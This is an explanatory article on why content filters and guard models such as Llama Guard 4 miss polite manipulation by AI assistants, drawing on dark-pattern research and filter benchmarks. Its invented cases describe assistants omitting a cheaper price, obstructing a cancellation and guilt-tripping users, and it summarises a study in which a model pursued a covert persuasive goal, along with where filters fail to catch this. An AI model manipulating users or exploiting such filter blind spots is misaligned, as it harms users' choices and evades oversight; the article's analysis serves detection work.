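# Polite manipulation by AI assistants: why content filters miss it and what dark-pattern research offers

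## What content filters check and what dark patterns are

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies that offer assistants commonly also run a content filter, which is software that checks what users write or what the model answers and flags or blocks text that breaks a written policy. These policies deal mainly with toxic, dangerous and illegal material. But an assistant can also work against its user in polite language. It can slant a comparison of phone contracts, leave out the cheapest one, flatter the user, or talk them out of making a complaint, all without writing anything that the policy forbids.

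Web designers knew a version of this problem years before chatbots became common. A checkout page can push people into a purchase they never wanted even if every sentence on it is polite. Such a page uses a dark pattern, or deceptive design, which steers people towards choices against their own interests or intentions. Researchers have catalogued dark patterns and measured their effects, and regulators in the US and the EU have brought cases over them.

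### How a content filter works

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes how filtering works in Azure OpenAI, a service through which the company sells access to language models. A user's message, the prompt, first goes to a set of classifiers, which are separate models that sort text into categories. They rate the prompt as safe, low, medium or high in severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If any rating reaches the threshold, which Microsoft sets at medium by default, the user gets an error instead of an answer. Otherwise, the language model writes a reply and the classifiers rate that too. The system withholds a reply that fails, or cuts it off if the text is already appearing on the user's screen as the model produces it.

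OpenAI's moderation service gives each text a score between 0 and 1 in 13 categories, indicating the classifier's confidence that the text belongs in each, and adds an overall yes-or-no flag. According to OpenAI, the language model still generates its reply as usual, and the developer's application has to act on the scores by showing the reply, holding it for a human reviewer, or replacing it with a stock message. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can trigger the flag because it may discuss the harmful thing it declines to help with.

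Developers train a language model by adjusting its internal numbers until it tends to write the replies they want. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues note in *AILUMINATE* (2025) that developers can also train a model to recognise and reject harmful requests. A filter inspects the text going into and coming out of the model without changing the model itself. If training has left a model prone to flattering people, a filter can at most catch the flattering replies, and only if flattery is one of the things it checks for.

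### Toxicity classifiers

The older kind of filter is the toxicity classifier, a model that scores text for rudeness, insults, threats, profanity or hate. Researchers have relied most on Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered free since 2017. Jigsaw designed it for comment sections. A publisher sends in a comment and gets back scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. In Google's programming tutorial *Get started with Perspective API*, a friendly greeting gets a low toxicity score. A manipulative reply from an assistant is usually friendly too, and it may keep the person in the discussion.

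The tool spread from comment sections to the development of language models. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used it to check their models' output and to clean their training text, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). The second use blurs the line between filtering and training a little, because the model never learns from the text that the classifier removes.

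*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool and is sharply critical of it. Perspective scores each text without the surrounding conversation or any information about who is speaking to whom. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which exactly half the comments were toxic, unlike any real forum. Researchers then used cut-offs such as 0.7 to classify texts as toxic or not, often without reporting which cut-off they chose. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. The system also scored only the first 501 characters of any input, which matters little for short comments, but many AI assistant replies are much longer.

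Jigsaw is closing the service. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day, cites lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced, and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text as a baseline for later classifiers.

### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained or instructed to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe under a list of hazards. Meta's Llama Guard 4 is a well-documented example. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the developer sends it an instruction, a list of unsafe categories, the conversation so far, and a request to judge only the last message. The model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories on the next line. If the last message came from the assistant,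 the developer must also include the user's question, because it provides context that Perspective did not receive. A developer who wants a score can use the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first word and set a threshold for it.

Developers can run the guard model on prompts, replies or both. According to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Hugging Face's copy of Meta's description of the model, checking prompts stops dangerous requests before the assistant answers, while checking replies gives the assistant a chance to handle them safely. Only the check on replies could help with polite manipulation, because the user has typically asked something harmless, like which phone contract to take.

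A filter's hazard taxonomy is the list of harms it checks for. Llama Guard 4 has fourteen categories. Meta took thirteen from MLCommons, a non-profit association that publishes tests for AI systems, and added the fourteenth. The current MLCommons list, which Ghosh and colleagues present, has twelve because it puts elections under specialised advice. It groups them into physical hazards, nonphysical hazards, and contextual hazards, which are harmful only in some settings.

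| Llama Guard 4 category | What an unsafe reply does or contains | MLCommons group |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Encourages or enables unlawful violence to people or animals | Physical |
| Non-violent crimes | Encourages or enables fraud, theft, threats, drug crime, hacking | Nonphysical |
| Sex-related crimes | Encourages or enables trafficking, assault, harassment | Physical |
| Child sexual exploitation | Describes or enables sexual abuse of children | Physical |
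| Defamation | False statements likely to injure a living person's reputation | Nonphysical |
| Specialised advice | Financial, medical or legal advice; calling dangerous things safe | Contextual |
| Privacy | Sensitive, nonpublic personal information | Nonphysical |
| Intellectual property | Possible violations of someone's rights | Nonphysical |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons | Physical |
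| Hate | Demeans people for characteristics such as race or religion | Nonphysical |
| Suicide and self-harm | Encourages or enables intentional self-harm | Physical |
| Sexual content | Erotica | Contextual |
| Elections | False information about how, when or where to vote | Contextual, under specialised advice |
| Code interpreter abuse | Attempts to attack the system that runs the model's code | None; Meta's addition |

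MLCommons built its list of hazards for a benchmark, a standard test for comparing assistants. The official version has 12,000 prompts, a thousand for each hazard, and each test is one question and one answer. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out hazards that build up over a longer conversation.

Manipulation is on neither list. Meta lets developers rewrite the categories in the prompt, so a developer could add it. They would then have to write a description of manipulation and test how well the guard model applied it.

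### Measuring a detector

Recall is the share of real cases that a detector catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Neither figure tells a reviewer how far to trust an alarm. For that one needs precision, the share of alarms that are right, and precision depends on the base rate, which is how common the behaviour is in the traffic being checked:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

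Hugging Face reports that Meta's guard model Llama Guard 4, for example, has a recall of 69% and a false-positive rate of 11% on Meta's in-house test of English replies. Suppose an assistant produces 10,000 replies and 100 of them are unsafe, a base rate of 1%. The guard model would catch 69 of the unsafe replies and miss 31. It would also flag 11% of the 9,900 harmless replies, producing 1,089 false alarms. Only 69 of the 1,158 flagged replies would be unsafe, a precision of about 6%, so a reviewer would have to read about 17 flagged replies for each unsafe one.

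Precision was much higher in Meta's test. The same page reports an F1 score of 61%, where F1 is an average of precision and recall that leans towards the lower of the two. Working backwards gives a precision of around 55%, though this is rough because Meta averaged its figures over thirteen categories. The detector works as well in the invented example as in the test, but unsafe replies are much rarer there, so false alarms far outnumber them.

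A developer can lower the threshold to catch more real cases, but this will also flag more harmless text. Some developers therefore report the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds at once and is 1 for a perfect classifier. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. The classifier does far worse on threatening harassment even though it is an open, fairly recognisable harm with a one-sentence definition. A harm that people find hard to define is unlikely to be easier to detect.

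### Dark patterns

The term "dark pattern" comes from Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer with a doctorate in cognitive science. Brignull (2010), in the 8 July blog post *Dark Patterns*, asked other designers for examples of a practice that did not yet have a name. Brignull wrote that ordinary bad design comes from laziness or mistakes, whereas these designs show great care and a sound understanding of psychology. The post excluded outright scams and focused on tricks used by legitimate companies, such as budget airlines that added insurance to customers' baskets unasked and mailing lists that demanded a long-forgotten password before letting anyone unsubscribe. One of the first examples came from physical supermarkets, which sell goods in bundles of different sizes so that shoppers cannot compare prices.

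In the same year, Brignull founded darkpatterns.org, now deceptive.design, to collect such designs. Deceptive Patterns' *Dr Harry Brignull* lists the EU's Digital Services Act and the California Privacy Rights Act among the laws that refer to concepts the site first documented. But Brignull chose the names to be memorable, and later called them, in Deceptive Patterns' *Part 3*, "more of a rallying cry to action" than a rigorous classification. Later researchers have built more careful classifications.

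Most web users have seen online forms with a box already ticked for an extra service or consent to marketing. Customers who don't want the option have to notice the tick and remove it. Deceptive Patterns' *Preselection* attributes the effectiveness of this design to the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already chosen.

Confirmshaming means wording the option to decline so that the person feels foolish or guilty for choosing it. In an example from Ecomobi's *Deceptive Patterns in UX*, a shop offers a discount code in return for an email address, and the link to decline reads "No thanks, I don't like saving money".

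Another dark pattern is a subscription that is quick to start but slow to cancel. UserTesting's *Deceptive patterns* calls this by designers' nickname for it, the "roach motel", after a brand of cockroach trap. It is a form of obstruction, which means making an action the user wants to take harder than necessary. Some sites even hide the unsubscribe button, according to the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *When Websites Make It Hard to Cancel*.

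A content filter would have very little text to score in these examples. The shaming link contains a sentence, but it is a mild remark about money. The ticked box and the hidden button use hardly any language. The manipulation becomes clear when we compare the page with one the customer could have been shown instead, with an empty box, a plain "No thanks", and a process for leaving as short as the one for signing up.

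Each of these dark patterns has a plausible counterpart in chat. An assistant can treat one option as already settled, answer a "no" with disappointment, or respond to a request to cancel with more questions. But the match is loose, because an inspector can photograph a web page and count the clicks, while a language model writes a new reply for every user, and perhaps no designer planned the trick. Can dark-pattern research still help find manipulation that content filters miss?

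## When influence becomes manipulation

Detecting manipulation in an assistant's replies requires a definition that can be applied to individual replies, but no definition is generally accepted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It also notes that researchers disagree about how to distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence.

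In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find that definitions of manipulation differ in how they treat incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. It has intent if its behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning towards some objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm is the hardest to determine, because it requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a single definition, but their four categories make it easier to see what other definitions include and leave out.

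### Four test cases

The choice of definition matters most in borderline cases. Here are four invented ones:

- Medical warning: four weeks after surgery to rebuild a knee ligament, a user asks for a plan to run a marathon next month. The assistant replies that running so soon could damage the new ligament, explains why, and suggests talking to the surgeon. All of this is true, and the user is unhappy to read it.
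- Retention offer: a user asks a streaming company's assistant to cancel a subscription. The assistant replies that the company has told it to offer departing customers three months at half price. It gives the price after that and adds that a "no" will cancel the subscription at once.
- Smoking request: a user who is trying to quit asks the assistant to talk them out of the next cigarette by whatever works. The assistant describes advanced lung disease in vivid detail and brings up the user's children.
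- Phone comparison: a user who wants low bills asks which of two phone contracts to take. The assistant lists three real advantages of the first and two real drawbacks of the second. It leaves out that the second costs a third less.

### Persuasion, deception, coercion and nudging

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define "persuasion" as any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist. They divide it into manipulation and rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Rational persuasion also has to suit its audience. El-Sayed and colleagues regard an argument full of technical terms that the listener cannot follow as manipulation in disguise. The medical warning is rational persuasion as long as the runner can understand the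 explanation.

Deception means causing false beliefs. El-Sayed et al. and Carroll et al. both treat it as a special case of manipulation, because people can also manipulate each other with the truth. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can mention some recent crashes. The phone comparison works the same way, and a fact-checker would find no false sentence in it.

Coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option. If a photo service threatens to delete a customer's pictures unless they renew today, the customer understands the situation and has a good reason to give in. Manipulation keeps the options available but interferes with how the person chooses between them. The retention offer is not coercion, because the user can still say no without losing anything.

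Nudging means arranging a choice so that people are more likely to choose well, without forcing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of a cafeteria manager who puts healthier food at eye level. Another is a surgeon who tells patients that an operation has a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate, which seems to make them more likely to agree to it. Some defenders of nudging argue that this cannot be manipulation because the surgeon has to phrase the figure somehow. The entry's counterexample is a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the car just as the door closes. Similarly, an assistant that compares two contracts has to put one of them first, but that does not excuse choosing the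 order to sell the more expensive one.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

In an influential 2019 account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A fuller version, which Carroll and colleagues quote, adds that the manipulator acts intentionally and exploits weaknesses in how the target makes decisions. One such weakness is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

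Of the four cases, only the phone comparison clearly involves hidden influence. The reply leaves out a price, and the user has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. In the other three replies, the influence is open. Even the phone comparison is manipulation on this account only if somebody intended the slant.

Carroll and colleagues also think manipulation probably has to be covert. If a person knows about an influence, they call it persuasion when the person meaningfully assents to it and coercion when the person does not. This works well for the smoker, who asked for the influence, and for the subscriber, who can take or refuse the discount. But the runner knows about the warning and does not want it, so the rule, taken literally, would make the warning coercion even though the runner is free to ignore it.

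It is also unclear how much has to be visible. The streaming company admits it wants the user to stay, but does not mention that many people who accept a temporary discount will forget to cancel when the price goes up. Carroll and colleagues ask whether people must understand how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or only that it is operating. They doubt that one answer fits every context. The strictest standard would make every reply from a language model covert, since even the developers do not fully understand how the model produces it.

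A more serious difficulty for the hidden-influence account is that some manipulation is not hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. Suppose the streaming assistant had answered, "After all the evenings we've spent together, you're just leaving?" Most people would call that manipulative even though they could see exactly what it was for. A defender of the account can reply that a user who recognises a guilt trip can weigh it like anything else, so a user who gives in has acted on a bad reason and has not been manipulated. But then confirmshaming would not be manipulation either, because everyone can read the shaming sentence on the button, and excluding it is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to learn from dark patterns.

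Some recent work on chatbots focuses instead on whether the aim is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) distinguishes a stated intent, such as informing the user, from a hidden one, such as selling them something more expensive. Under the first paper's definition, the phone comparison is manipulation if, say, the assistant's operator earns a commission on the first contract. The guilt trip still doesn't count, because its aim is obvious.

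The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main alternatives for philosophers who want to count guilt trips as manipulation. One treats manipulation as trickery that puts a person in a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, undeserved guilt or too much attention to a minor detail. The other treats it as pressure that makes refusal unpleasant but not impossible, as when a patient takes a drug because the doctor would otherwise be upset. Neither covers everything that people call manipulation. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen therefore argues that the word has no strict definition, only typical features that a case can have to varying degrees. If Cohen is right, a detector should produce a score instead of a yes or no.

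### Means and outcomes

El-Sayed and colleagues drop the requirement of secrecy and focus on how a reply influences people. Under their definition, a reply is manipulative if it meets three conditions: it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do; it works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to undermine the person's ability to make the decision well and for themselves. The definition does not mention the intentions of the model or its developer.

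They therefore separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage manipulation does to someone's decision-making, whatever they decide. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the decision. Either can occur without the other. An assistant might use only good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder, which would be an outcome harm without a process harm. Conversely, an assistant might frighten someone into a choice that turns out well.

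El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm, partly because outcomes depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories can help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. They note that technology companies have mainly tried to prevent harmful outcomes, such as self-harm. The hazard taxonomies of content filters reflect the same priority.

On this account, the phone comparison is manipulation whether or not the user falls for it. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking as one way a model can distort a choice. The retention offer is not manipulative as worded, but it might be if the assistant presented the discount as something the user was about to lose. El-Sayed and colleagues also list politeness and flattery, under trust and rapport. But because rapport also makes people more receptive to good arguments, as they point out, a courteous tone is weak evidence of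 manipulation.

The smoking request is harder because it relies largely on fear and guilt, and the user's consent does not turn them into evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that people willingly seek out persuasion from coaches, but they call a fitness coach's body shaming manipulative even when it is mixed with sound health advice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, it is doubtful that graphic pictures of what smoking does are manipulative, even if they tell people nothing new. The vivid description of lung disease is probably acceptable because a strong emotion can be a fair response to the facts, but telling the smoker that their children will stop loving them would not be.

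*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) measured process and outcome separately. The nine experiments at Google DeepMind had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, finance or health question with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one side. In one version, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. The researchers counted the manipulative tactics in the model's messages and recorded how far people changed their beliefs and whether they would act on those beliefs, for example by committing money.

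The model's use of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed, so counting suspicious phrases is a poor way to measure harm. Changes of mind don't reliably measure manipulation either, because a participant may have responded to a good argument in the same conversation. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy."

### Definition by effect

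Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, adapt the idea of dark patterns to conversation. They define these patterns by manipulative steering, which means "predictably shifting a user away from their stated or reasonably inferred interests". They attribute no intent to the model and do not require any from the developer, since it is often unclear whether someone designed a behaviour or it emerged in training. The word "dark" refers to the effect and its lack of transparency, so a friendly reply can qualify.

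They also give a looser definition, in which manipulative or deceptive strategies steer users towards beliefs or actions "they might not otherwise adopt". That phrase alone would also cover good teaching, and calling the strategies manipulative makes the definition circular. The reference to the user's interests is mainly what separates manipulation from other influence.

It also changes the result for the retention offer. If the user is leaving because they no longer watch anything, and discounts predictably keep such people paying for months, the reply works against their interests even though the company has disclosed everything. The smoking request, which was a hard case for the account based on means, is now easy to classify because the assistant is helping the user do what they asked for.

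| Case | Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Awareness and assent (Carroll and colleagues) | Means (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Effect (Shi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical warning | No | No, but coercion if taken literally | No, it gives facts and reasons | Depends on whether the user's wish or their health counts |
| Retention offer | No, the aim is disclosed | No, the user can refuse | No, unless the wording exploits a bias | Yes, if it keeps people who have good reason to leave |
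| Smoking request | No, the user asked for it | No, the user assented | Possibly, because of the fear and guilt | No, it serves the user's aim |
| Phone comparison | Yes, if someone intended the slant | Probably, the omission is covert | Yes, it is cherry-picking | Yes, if users tend to take the dearer contract |

Only the phone comparison can be manipulation under all four accounts. Even there, two of the answers depend on what somebody intended and what users go on to do, neither of which is in the reply.

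### Does manipulation need a manipulator?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases purchases. The algorithm could easily end up with designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. According to Carroll and colleagues, language models can also pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating internet text, or because their training rewards them for winning people's approval. A slanted phone comparison might come from a company's instructions, or from training text with more advertisements for one network than for the other.

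Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require intent for manipulation, which fits the ordinary picture of a manipulator with a plan and rules out accidents. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that does something covert and harmful once, while trying out actions more or less at random during training. It seems odd to call that manipulation.

But even among humans, manipulation may require little intent. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty, and Manne thinks the gifts are manipulative even though the woman does not consciously intend to cause guilt.

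Some researchers define intent without assuming that the system has a mind. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises a test by Ward and colleagues, in which a system intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose one course of action over another. The test is whether the system would still have preferred its choice if the outcome had been guaranteed either way. In the phone case, a tester could tell the model that the user has already signed the first contract and cannot change it, and ask for the comparison again. If the cheaper price now appears, the model probably left it out earlier to steer the choice. If the price is still missing, the cause may be bad data or a careless summary. But Carroll and colleagues caution that researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent in AI systems, and that a language model's expectations about the world are hard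 to determine from the outside.

The philosopher Michael Klenk takes a position between requiring intent and ignoring it. His *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) defines manipulation as influence that serves a goal or function, where the person or system that chose the means of influence did not choose it to show people their reasons. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers in, even if no single employee intended that. YouTube's "watch next" list has the function of holding people's attention, and it selects videos without aiming to show viewers good reasons to watch them. To apply this definition to the phone comparison, one can ask what the assistant would have written if its purpose had been to show the user the reasons on both sides, in which case it would surely have mentioned the price.

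Klenk's view may be too broad. If training has made a model write whatever people approve of, approval might explain even its most honest and careful answers, and all of them would count as manipulative. Klenk acknowledges that keeping the view from being too broad remains a challenge.

An incentive to manipulate cannot replace intent as the test for manipulation, because Carroll and colleagues show that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A system may never act on an incentive, and an untrained one could in principle manipulate someone by chance. Incentives are still useful to investigators, because an assistant whose developer rewards it for keeping subscribers deserves closer inspection than one whose reward doesn't depend on whether they stay.

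Tarsney (2024) argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that the definition should leave out mental states. A system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. This seems the better approach for detection, since the user in the phone case overpays by the same amount whether the slant came from an instruction or from the training data. Intent matters more for deciding whom to blame and how to fix the problem, and it is also part of some legal tests.

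### Good advice that users dislike

If manipulation means moving people away from what they want, the medical warning wrongly counts as manipulation, because the runner asked for a training plan and got a reason to stay at home. Honest doctors would also be manipulating their patients every day. A developer who trained an assistant to avoid manipulation in this sense would get one that tells people what they want to hear.

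Shi and colleagues can answer that their definition refers to interests, and that the runner has an interest in a working knee. But somebody has to infer those interests, and a company might infer that its customers are best off staying with the company. Tarsney's definition leaves less room for that inference. A statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. If the runner would endorse waiting under those conditions, the warning, however unwelcome, has moved them toward that choice. Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could approximate them by briefing a group of people properly, giving them time, and asking what they would choose.

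A true warning can still fail the test. Some runners would accept the risk even with full information, perhaps because a close friend is running the same race. A reply that describes only the worst possible outcomes could frighten such a runner into giving up the race, and it would then be manipulative even if every sentence were true. It would have the same fault as the phone comparison. A complete and balanced warning is much less likely to fail, since it supplies most of the information that the semi-ideal conditions require.

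The standard is deliberately based on what users would endorse, not on what is good for them. Tarsney points out that a standard based on users' objective good would allow an AI system to hide vaccine side effects so that people keep believing, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. Telling benign paternalism from manipulation would then require controversial value judgements, and in practice developers or regulators would make them.

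Tarsney also holds AI systems to a stricter standard than people. A car maker may advertise its safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a more credible one. We tolerate this because we expect it from advertisers and can allow for it. People who ask an assistant to compare two contracts are less likely to be on their guard, and a single assistant can give the same slanted answer to millions of people.

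A definition of manipulation has to consider the means as well as the effect, or it will miss some cases. Suppose the assistant shames the runner into waiting, and the runner would have endorsed waiting anyway. The effect is good and no sentence is false, yet the assistant has used the runner's shame instead of giving reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers think manipulation can be wrong even if it benefits the person.

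### What a detector would have to know

Under a workable test that combines these ideas, a reply is manipulative if it is likely to change what the user believes or does by bypassing their judgement, and the user has not knowingly asked for that kind of influence. Of the four replies as written, only the phone comparison is manipulative by this test. However, the smoker who asked for "whatever works" did not agree to invented statistics.

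To apply the test, a detector would have to know the user's aim. Without the smoker's request, the reply about lung disease and children looks like an attempt to frighten a stranger. The streaming discount is relevant if the subscriber has complained about the price, but not if they no longer watch anything. The user may have stated that aim only in an earlier message, or the detector may have to infer it.

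A detector would also have to identify the means of influence, which are not always visible in the text. It can find shaming by reading the response, but it needs the price list to notice the missing price in the phone comparison. To find out whether the assistant concealed a commercial aim, it needs the company's instructions to the model.

Finally, the detector would need to estimate the reply's likely effect. Researchers can measure this by giving some people the suspect reply and others a neutral one that includes both prices, then comparing how many in each group choose the more expensive contract. A detector that checks one reply at a time cannot run such an experiment, so it has to rely on earlier ones with similar replies.

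## Why polite manipulation passes content filters

A user of a meditation app asks its AI assistant how to cancel an annual plan. The assistant thanks them for two years of practice and says it completely understands. It then gives three reasons to wait: a new sleep course starts next month, the user would lose a 140-day streak, and people who rejoin later pay a higher price. It closes by wishing them a restful evening. All three reasons are true, but the reply never explains how to cancel.

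This invented reply is a case of obstruction. The user now has to ask again, and some users will put it off until the plan renews for another year. A content filter would probably let the reply through. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. A filter reports only what its policy lists.
2. The usual policies list content that is harmful in itself or helps someone harm others, and seldom what a reply does to the person reading it.
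3. Whether a reply manipulates depends on facts outside its text, such as what the user wants, which options the assistant left out, and what the operator gains.
4. Courteous wording lacks the signals that toxicity classifiers learned.

None of these is true of every filter, and they don't all have to be true for a filter to miss manipulation. If a guard model's list omits manipulation, that alone is a reason to expect the model to miss it. If a developer adds it, the model still has to recognise it, which is harder without the missing facts.

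### The example under Llama Guard 4's categories

Most of the fourteen categories Meta describes for Llama Guard 4 are unrelated to a meditation app, but three come fairly close to applying.

The specialised advice category fits poorly. The assistant did point out that rejoining costs more, but this is an ordinary remark about a price. A guard model that counted it as financial advice would also have to flag an honest suggestion to cancel before the renewal date. The category would fit better if the assistant had warned that the user's insomnia would return without the app.

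Another category is non-violent crimes, which includes fraud and scams. Meta describes it as covering content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" such crimes, as when an assistant helps a fraudster write a phishing email. The meditation assistant is not helping anyone commit a crime, and nothing it wrote is false.

Meta's Elections category may come closest in spirit to covering polite manipulation, because it protects people who are trying to find out how to do something. A reply that gives the wrong date for an election violates it. But Meta limits the category to factually incorrect information. If someone asked how to vote and the assistant gave three true reasons to stay at home, without mentioning a polling place, that reply would not violate it.

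Going by these descriptions, Llama Guard 4 should label the cancellation reply "safe".

### Do filters go beyond their lists?

A filter might still catch harms that aren't on its list. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers train older safety classifiers on thousands of texts labelled safe or unsafe under a policy. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. It could therefore flag an unlisted harm that resembles those examples, or miss a listed one that doesn't.

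Test results follow the lists quite closely. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including guard models and general-purpose language models instructed to act as filters. It tested 23 of them on 1,000 harmful replies, 100 in each of ten categories, and 300 harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 caught 82% of the harmful replies. It caught between 85% and 96% in eight of the categories, but only 53% for harmful manipulation and 43% for a category covering plagiarism, academic cheating, fake credentials and spam. Meta's list includes fraud but has no category for psychological manipulation, general misinformation or plagiarism. OpenAI's moderation service, which also has no category for manipulation, was weakest on the same two, at 32% and 40%.

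Part of the explanation is that both categories were hard for all 23 systems, which averaged 78% for manipulation and 72% for cheating. But Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's service scored well below those averages, as one would expect if their lists were limiting them.

The premise doesn't hold for general-purpose models. Waibl and colleagues gave these models only a short instruction to classify the text as harmful or not, with no list. GPT-5.2 caught 89% of the manipulation replies, and Ministral 3B, a much smaller model, caught 95%. Such a filter could flag the cancellation reply if it classifies an unhelpful but friendly answer as harmful.

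### What the BELLS-O scores measure

The leading systems in BELLS-O caught roughly 93% to 96% of harmful content, and most flagged less than 1% of harmless content. The table shows results on replies for some of the best and some of the weaker systems.

| System | Harmful replies caught, all categories | Harmful manipulation caught | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B (general-purpose) | 96.1% | 95.0% | 6.9% |
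| Qwen3Guard 8B (guard model, strict setting) | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (general-purpose) | 95.4% | 89.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (guard model) | 82.3% | 53.0% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 69.9% | 32.0% | 0.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B (guard model) | 18.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Waibl and colleagues define harmful manipulation as scams, fraud, phishing, psychological manipulation and misinformation, and they report one score for the whole category. A filter could score very well by recognising phishing emails and fake news, so the top rows don't show that a good filter stops nine out of ten manipulative replies.

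Even the examples of psychological manipulation differ from the cancellation reply. In the sample that Waibl and colleagues print, a user asks how to make people feel that they are not good enough without the user around, and the reply recommends "relentless critique and isolation". Here the user wants to manipulate people outside the conversation. A filter can recognise this reply because it openly discusses how to undermine someone's confidence, whereas the cancellation reply discusses sleep courses and prices.

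The samples are also deliberately blatant. Waibl and colleagues kept only requests that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. A language model without the usual safety training wrote the replies, and a second model rephrased them, which removed some of the hedging. This is a sensible way to compare filters on content they ought to catch, but it is weak evidence of how they would handle a reply that reasonable people might disagree over. Because the harmless samples were clear-cut too, the low false-alarm rates don't show that these filters could tell the cancellation reply from an honest retention offer.

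The low scores are more informative than the high ones, because a filter that misses half of the explicit advice on manipulating other people is unlikely to detect an assistant quietly doing it. Catching 95% of such advice doesn't show whether a filter would detect the assistant's own manipulation.

### Do hazard lists ever protect the reader?

Some content filter categories, such as Meta's for self-harm and specialised advice, are partly meant to protect the user, but they concern harmful outcomes rather than unfair influence.

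Lists made for a particular platform can go further. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) presents the 25 categories that the gaming platform Roblox uses. These include scams, prohibited advertising practices, promotional offers, requests for donations and paid random items, whose contents buyers learn only after paying. One example from the paper's process for generating training data is an advertisement that hurries buyers by claiming limited stock, a familiar trick in online shops. But the categories come from Roblox's community standards and mostly deal with what people post or advertise on the platform. None of them covers an assistant that steers its own user. The paper's public test set of 2,872 examples also has only five on cheating and scams, three on prohibited advertising and two on paid random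 items.

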